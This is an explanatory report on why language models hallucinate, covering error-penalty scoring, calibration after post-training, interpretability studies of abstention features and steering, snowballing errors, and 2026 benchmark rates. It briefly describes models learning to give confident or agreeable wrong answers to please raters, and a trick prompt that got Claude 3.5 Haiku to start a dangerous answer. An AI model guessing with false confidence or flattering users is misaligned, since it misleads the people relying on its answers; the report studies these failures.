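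No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A made-up meaning for an abbreviation does little damage, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could be dangerous. OpenAI's December 2025 guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers. A test that applies a penalty without stating it therefore favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the test's designers wanted.

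### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric evaluation, in which each question states how the test scores errors and abstentions. For example, a question might state that a correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect answer loses 1 point, and an abstention earns 0, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. Developers could add these instructions to the benchmarks they already use. This would matter more than creating another specialized hallucination test, because few leaderboards include such tests.

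In February 2026 they tested how this would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard. The four models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions came from SimpleQA. The safeguard is a consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system outputs the first answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know".

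Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
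| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would reject the check and miss the drop in the error rate, which is the first column minus the second. For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

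With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy. Accuracy is the score at L = 0, where the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so in the third step it instead picks the better of its two answers. The small accuracy gains therefore come from having a second attempt.

The second column also shows that a penalty would favour the check even if the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the rule lets a model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do, so a cautious model no longer has to lose on accuracy.

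At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model chose to give were right. The check improved these scores too.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In all cases but one, the four models abstained more when the stated threshold rose, though not enough. Models in other tests have responded less. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even when the stated penalty was so high that they should have abstained on most.

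*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wording. The main test used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

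One possible reason is that the models estimated their own accuracy poorly. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. These models therefore seem to have trouble both estimating their chances and applying the rule, although some also weighed their own view of the answer. A high abstention rate under a stated penalty is not enough to show that a model is following the rule.

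Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical objection, that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who wants to know when a bridge opened just asks. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions scoring and keep guessing when it doesn't.

Moon's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model shows that caution learned in training can disappear when the prompt changes slightly. After training on questions with stated confidence thresholds, the model answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, an instruction unrelated to confidence, the model answered more than 90%. Moon tested only one small model and one training method.

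A company that deploys a model could state the penalty in its standing instructions, so users wouldn't have to. That helps only if the model follows the rule, and someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. Open-rubric tests don't measure whether a model can judge the stakes of an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with unstated, context-specific penalties could measure this, although different harms are hard to quantify. This is a good reason to keep such tests as well, but it doesn't justify accuracy-only scoring, which rewards guessing whether or not anyone states the rule.

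### What post-training adds

Post-training affects a model more directly than benchmarks do, because it changes the model's weights. The best-known early example of its effect on calibration is GPT-4, from 2023, which was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after post-training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams used to test them, so post-training had changed the model's confidence without much changing how many questions it got right.

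A likely reason is that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, while preference training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely, with no comparable pressure to keep the model's probabilities accurate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one further trained on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through preference training and was significantly miscalibrated.

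Moon found a change in the same direction in four families of open models. Preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (the average probability of the chosen option minus the accuracy) by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Dividing all of a model's token scores by one well-chosen constant before turning them into probabilities returned calibration to about its earlier level. The training had exaggerated the model's confidence but left its ranking of which answers were more likely largely intact.

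This doesn't happen with every method. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across model sizes, post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the pretrained ones and better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

Human raters may also encourage guessing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the chatbot for answers the second model rates highly. A rater who doesn't look up a date can't tell whether it is right, but can see that one answer is specific and the other is hedged. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one, so models learn to sound as if they know. Training could also reward agreeable answers, since a rater with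 a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that shares it.

That essay makes an argument without measurements, so it can't show how much raters contribute. Human feedback can also improve accuracy, as GPT-4's large gains on TruthfulQA showed. Developers can change the reward directly, without waiting for leaderboards to change. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training in which wrong answers lose points and abstaining is allowed.

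### Incentives or architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They attribute hallucination to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They argue that a transformer always computes a next token and has no mechanism for withholding one. Its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge of the world, so it can't detect that a fact is missing. Where the training text is sparse, it fills the gap with text that fits those patterns. On this view, rewards can change how a model phrases its answers but can't remove the cause of hallucination.

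Researchers tested a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's answer against a structured database and forces an abstention if the database doesn't support it. They report that no false answers got through on two sets of facts, about US rivers and philosophers. Prompting and fine-tuning the model to abstain did not stop it from giving false answers.

The experiment shows that an external check works when a reliable database covers the question, but it can't show that nothing else works. A check that only accepts answers found in a correct database will block false ones almost by definition, whatever caused them. If the database doesn't cover a question, the system can only abstain.

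A transformer always outputs tokens, but it can still withhold an answer, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce this response, but they argue that it is only a learned pattern, unconnected to what the model doesn't know. The SimpleQA figures are evidence against that. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions without any external checker, and it was right far more often on the questions it chose to answer than on those it answered only when told to guess, so its abstentions helped predict where it would fail. A model can do this without a concept of truth if it has some internal signal that correlates with being right.

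A weaker version of the architectural argument is more plausible. No scoring rule can supply a birthday that was missing from the training text, and a model confident in a learned misconception will repeat it under almost any penalty. Moon's results also suggest that stating a penalty may not be enough to make a model apply it. For high-stakes uses, these are good reasons to check answers against an outside source.

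The case for incentives is also incomplete. The consistency-check experiment shows which safeguard would rank higher on a scoreboard, but it didn't involve training a model under the new scoring, so it can't show how far hallucination would fall if the main benchmarks changed. The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggests there is a lot of room for improvement, since one model made fewer than a third as many errors as the other and its accuracy was less than five points lower.

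## How a model decides internally whether to answer

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong, so the network must carry some information about which questions those are. Since 2024, researchers have located parts of this signal in several models. By strengthening or weakening it, they can make a model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player, or name a sport for someone it has no information about. But the signal is often present even when the model gives a false answer, and it isn't always clear what the signal measures.

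### How researchers read and change a network's activity

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer of the model adds to these numbers. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, such as the name in a question, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers process each token's hidden state separately. After the final layer, the hidden state of the last prompt token determines the scores for the first token of the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 28 layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

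A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list, which they call directions. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether the coming answer will be right. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation.

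A probe or a feature shows only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, researchers can steer the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction d to the hidden state x while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If the output changes as predicted, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the feature probably plays a part in producing the answer.

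### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In one test, they used the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognize. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they used the chat format to ask which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

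To see where the apology came from, they built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which. Their account runs as follows:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. These push the model towards an apology.
2. The name Michael Batkin activates "unknown name" features, which add to that push.
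3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but their push is weaker, so the model apologizes.
4. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The model therefore abstains by default and answers only if something turns that default off. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this counter-intuitive. But it fits the two stages of training, since a pretrained model guesses, and post-training has to teach it to abstain.

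Lindsey and colleagues then tested the account on the real model. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes answered "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to their prediction, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain about Jordan. They had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

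### A familiar name and a missing fact

The same account offers an explanation for one real hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

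None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually abstained. The familiar name had apparently turned off the default even though the model could not name a paper by Karpathy, so the model produced a plausible title.

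This may help explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. A researcher's name can appear in thousands of training documents while the link between that name and any particular title is weak, so a check based on the name would let the model answer. However, the evidence is one worked example. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

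### Steering models towards abstention or invention

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in three small open models, two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did.

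The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered this model's chat version on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model abstain almost every time, and also made it abstain on a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, when it had abstained without steering. But this lowered the abstention rate across all the questions only slightly. Editing the weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction lowered it much more. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, with 8 and 9 billion weights.

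The "unknown" feature also changed how the model looked up facts. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a named entity, such as a player's birthplace. These heads attended less to the name when the feature was strong, even for names the model recognized. The feature may therefore weaken recall as well as encourage abstention.

The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, before any chat training, yet the features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. A likely explanation is that pretraining produces the familiarity signal and post-training connects it to declining to answer.

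### Early commitment and late correction

Recognizing a name doesn't help when a question has no answer, or when the answer isn't in the document the question is about. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. It used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover open questions without a definite answer, questions about a single passage, and questions that require combining several documents.

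They first listed the tokens with which models begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The margin for a question x, just before the model produces its first token, is

Δ(x) = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question. Since e^3.25 is about 26, the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

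Nguyen and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The mean AUROC was 0.811, and individual results ranged from 0.640 to 0.913.

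AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model could rank every pair correctly and still answer every question if all its margins were positive. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models were set to answer these questions even though they had some information that the questions were unanswerable.

Because each layer adds to the hidden state, the margin is approximately the sum of contributions from all the attention heads and MLP sublayers. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of these components a dial that ranged from off to on, and trained the dials to separate the two types of question. They then added pressure to turn every dial on in one run and off in another. The circuit consisted of the components whose dials resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2% of all components. Some of these components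 promote answering, and others promote abstaining.

The components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers. Through the first 80% of the network, the running total rose in favour of answering, whether or not the model eventually abstained. After that point, it fell sharply for unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. For unanswerable questions it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell, but not below zero.

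Multiplying the output of the abstaining components by up to three reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but the models also abstained on more of the answerable questions, 41.5% instead of 32%. Even multiplying by 1,000 did not eliminate the wrong answers. Strengthening the answering components enough removed nearly all abstentions on answerable questions.

The labels for the two groups are only approximate. Removing the answering components should have made the models abstain more, but 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The margin also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components evidently carry information about whether a question is answerable and also push the model to answer.

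Adding up the contributions loses some of this information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's separate contributions, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did. A similar classifier that used random components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. On two benchmarks that the first classifier had not been trained on, its average gain was smaller, at 6.9 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what unanswerable questions look like in a particular benchmark.

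Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. That description fits their test questions better than it fits the birthday examples. A stranger's birthday has a correct answer even if the model never learned it, and the study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Why an abstention signal is not knowledge of the truth

Kazei examined this difference with 784 questions in three groups: well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. It answered every obscure question and got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong person as the Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars, which was Rod Steiger. The model seems to have responded to signs that a question was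 about recent events, such as a year, rather than to its own uncertainty.

A probe can pick up the same cues, so Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words and topic. The hidden state added 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B in predicting whether the model would abstain or give a false answer. It added at most 3 points, which is within the noise, in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be correct.

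Llama 3.2 3B did much better on that second task, gaining 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. Kazei notes that the Llama 3 models went through a training stage that taught them to abstain on questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This suggests that training can strengthen the signal, though a comparison of three models can't establish the cause.

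Steering Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state toward abstention turned most false answers into responses that began like an abstention, often with the word "As". Only about a third of those responses ended as abstentions, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the hidden state produced abstentions at the same rate. Steering in the opposite direction turned most abstentions into false answers but left correct answers intact. The steering direction therefore controls how the response begins and apparently has little to do with the stored facts.

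The decision also seems to involve more than one signal. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that a model's confidence in its answer separates correct answers from the rest but barely separates wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety. Steering along one direction also affects the other kinds of abstention, so strengthening the "missing knowledge" direction might also make a model refuse more requests on safety grounds.

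None of these signals measures whether a statement is true. A learned misconception would probably produce internal activity similar to that of a known fact, because the name is familiar and the model readily produces an answer. A detector that reads this activity could therefore miss the misconception, even if it works well on invented answers.

### Snowballing

These mechanisms act before the first token of the answer. Once a model has started a false answer, it continues from what it has already written. If someone asks whether 97 is prime and the model begins with "No", the natural continuation is a pair of factors, and any pair it gives will be wrong.

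Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of the false claims did not come from missing knowledge.

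When a trick prompt got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin a dangerous answer, Anthropic found that features promoting grammar and consistency kept it going. It refused only after finishing a sentence. Similar features may be one reason models continue a false explanation once they have begun it, although Anthropic did not test this.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how snowballing changes with model size. The models wrote long answers without a separate reasoning stage, and a version of Claude with web search checked each claim. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, a claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two probabilities rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest.

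The ratio grew mainly because larger models made fewer errors after supported claims. The chance of such an error fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance of an error after a false claim, which is roughly 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the largest. The largest model was more accurate in both cases, but its advantage was smaller after a false claim.

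Errors also became more common towards the end of an answer. These are the results for open-ended factual questions:

| Model | Claims supported overall | Claims false at the start | Relative rise in false claims by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% |

Despite its title, *Reliability Scales Inversely* reports that the 32-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smallest model even at the end of an answer, when about 28% of its claims were false, compared with about 72% for the smallest. The larger model deteriorated faster, but it started with a much lower error rate.

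Two false claims in a row don't prove that one caused the other, since both could come from a subject the model has learned poorly. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. Chakrabarti then ran a stronger model alongside the one being tested. Where the two models' probabilities differed sharply, the system lowered the probability of tokens with an unusual degree of disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%, which is good evidence that errors during writing matter, though some of the benefit might come from the stronger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, not as a practical safeguard.

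### Reasoning against priors

A model can also answer wrongly when it has learned all the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. Their illustrative example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. A model might choose Einstein because his name appears so often with the theory.

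The study tested four commercial models without web search, at two levels of reasoning effort. It also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist, to check whether the model had learned it.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors with names only | Errors with both profiles supplied | Errors where both separate answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
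| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.2% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

The last column is a share of the errors, not of all questions. In six of the eight settings, more than half the errors were cases where the model picked the wrong scientist despite answering both separate questions correctly. Missing knowledge mattered too. At low effort, GPT-5.2 was wrong 7.9% of the time when it had both facts right and 34.5% of the time when it did not.

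Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated the errors. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 a little, but Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini's low error rates should be read with some caution because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

They explain the errors as a contest between the association that the question calls for and a more common one, the shortcut. Under their assumptions,

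P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ training frequency of the shortcut / training frequency of the right association

If the shortcut was ten times as common in the training text, the wrong answer would be at least about ten times as likely. This assumes the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues could not see the training text, so they could not check the frequencies either.

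A simple preference for famous people does not explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. If a shortcut is responsible, it must be more specific, such as a link between a scientist and a particular award or university.

The models also made errors on a set of 500 everyday questions that stated the deciding condition in the prompt, at rates ranging from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In one question, the user has to pass a message to someone running the supertitles at a live show, and the model recommended walking over to talk instead of sending a chat message. Many of these errors are arguably reasoning mistakes rather than hallucinations, because the model recommends a poor action without inventing a fact.

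These models are more capable than the small open models used in most of the circuit studies, though newer versions have replaced them. Outside researchers can see only the models' answers, so they can't tell from the experiment whether the errors come from an early commitment like the one Nguyen and colleagues found.

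## How often current models state falsehoods

Outsiders can measure how often a model gives false answers, but the published rates vary widely. In early September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra had first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI then changed. Days later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent AI testing company, put the same model's rate at 51%.

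These figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. A hallucination rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search the web, how the test treats "I don't know", and whether the tester divides the number of false answers by the number of all questions or only some of them.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The 51% comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025. Its questions come from academic and industry sources and cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models have to answer from memory, without a search tool or supplied documents.

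The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If R, W, P and N are the percentages of responses with these four grades, the benchmark's three measures are

accuracy = R

net score = R − W

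hallucination rate = W / (W + P + N)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and applies an error penalty of L = 1, so a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

### Three rates for one model

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* when it runs at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It therefore answers 12% of the questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%. The exact rate could be anywhere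 from 51% to 63% because the two published figures are whole numbers.

Out of 3,000 questions, that is about 2,370 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 partial answers or abstentions. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to 12% of all questions, 13% of those where it gave a definite answer, and 57% of those it failed to answer correctly. The 13% is the most useful figure for a reader who has an answer from the model and wants to know how likely it is to be false. The 57% is more informative about what happens when a question goes beyond the model's knowledge.

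Even the 13% applies only to questions about as hard as these. Artificial Analysis removes questions that most models have learned to answer, so the error rate on everyday questions is probably lower.

The score also doesn't come entirely from one model, because Anthropic sends some of the messages flagged by its safety filters to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, this happened in about 8% of tasks in its main set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions.

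### Claude, GPT and Gemini in late 2026

The table adds results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026). All figures are for version 1.1. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
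| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | 13–21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | at most 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% | at most 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | at most 4% |

The figure for Opus 5.5 follows from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published when it launched version 1.1. Together they imply an accuracy of about 65%. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was between about 65% and 77%, and its share of wrong answers was between 13% and 21%. For the Gemini models, the hallucination rate is the upper limit on the share of wrong answers, since a model can't be wrong on a larger share of all questions than of those it failed to answer correctly.

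Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but makes more false statements. It failed to answer about 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for Fable 5.2, so it had more opportunities to guess. The two-point gap in hallucination rate between Fable 5.2 and Astra is too small to rank them, because Fable's rate rests on about 630 questions and could move by four points in either direction by chance.

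The Gemini models guess far less than the others, but they also answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Argon's net score is no higher than 64, so with a hallucination rate of 4%, it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. If Argon's accuracy were 60%, it would be wrong on 1.6% of the questions. It would then score about 58 to Fable's 67 with an error penalty of 1, and about 55 to Fable's 43 with a penalty of 3. The two would tie at a penalty of about 1.8.

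A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. The third-lowest rate on version 1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights. On version 1, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model that gets 30 of 1,000 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 960 has a hallucination rate of 10/970, or about 1%. It would be of little use as a source of facts, and its net score is only 2.

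Results also differ by subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that in its first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Newer models have replaced all three, but a hospital and a law firm may still have reason to choose different models.

### Why the two versions don't compare

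Version 1 had 6,000 questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected flawed ones, and added new ones. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

For example, suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 40. If the tester deletes 200 easy questions that the model got right, accuracy falls to 50% and the net score to 25, although the model hasn't changed. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because it excludes right answers, but adding new questions could raise or lower it.

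The net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so some models must have dropped considerably more than most. The rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra (version 1, September) to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (version 1.1, November) therefore does not show that OpenAI's models became more prone to guessing.

Much larger differences are still informative. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, it took first place with a net score of 13, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable 5 later reached 43 on the same version, and Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on version 1.1. The version change tended to lower scores, so it can't explain that rise.

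### Tests that allow search or grade longer work

Google's FACTS Leaderboard, from December 2025, combines four tests. One asks for answers based on a supplied document, one tests recall from memory, one gives the model a search tool, and one asks about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-generated and lightly edited summary for journalists, gives these scores:

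| Model | Document | Memory | Search | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

Abstentions lower a model's score on the memory test, so a low score can mean that the model is cautious, and the score alone doesn't show how many falsehoods it produced. GPT-5 declined to answer 13% of the questions and got 64.3% of the rest right, so it was wrong on about 31% of all the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45%. The summary counts abstentions as false statements when it concludes from Gemini's average that even the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time.

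All three models did better on the search test than on the memory test, Opus 4.5 by almost 43 points. The two tests ask different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues' experiment provides cleaner evidence that outside text helps, because they kept the questions the same when they supplied scientists' profiles.

These models are also about a year old. Google designed the benchmark and took first place on it, though it keeps some questions private and accepts models from other companies.

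Some tests of longer work penalize false statements much more heavily. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, models prepare documents from case files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A model could do well on short factual questions but badly under this rule, because a long document gives it many more chances to make an error.

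### Does scale help?

Larger models generally get more facts right. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience among models with public weights. Chakrabarti found a similar pattern in long answers by Qwen3 models.

Size does less to stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know the answer. In the November 2025 results, Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest at the time.

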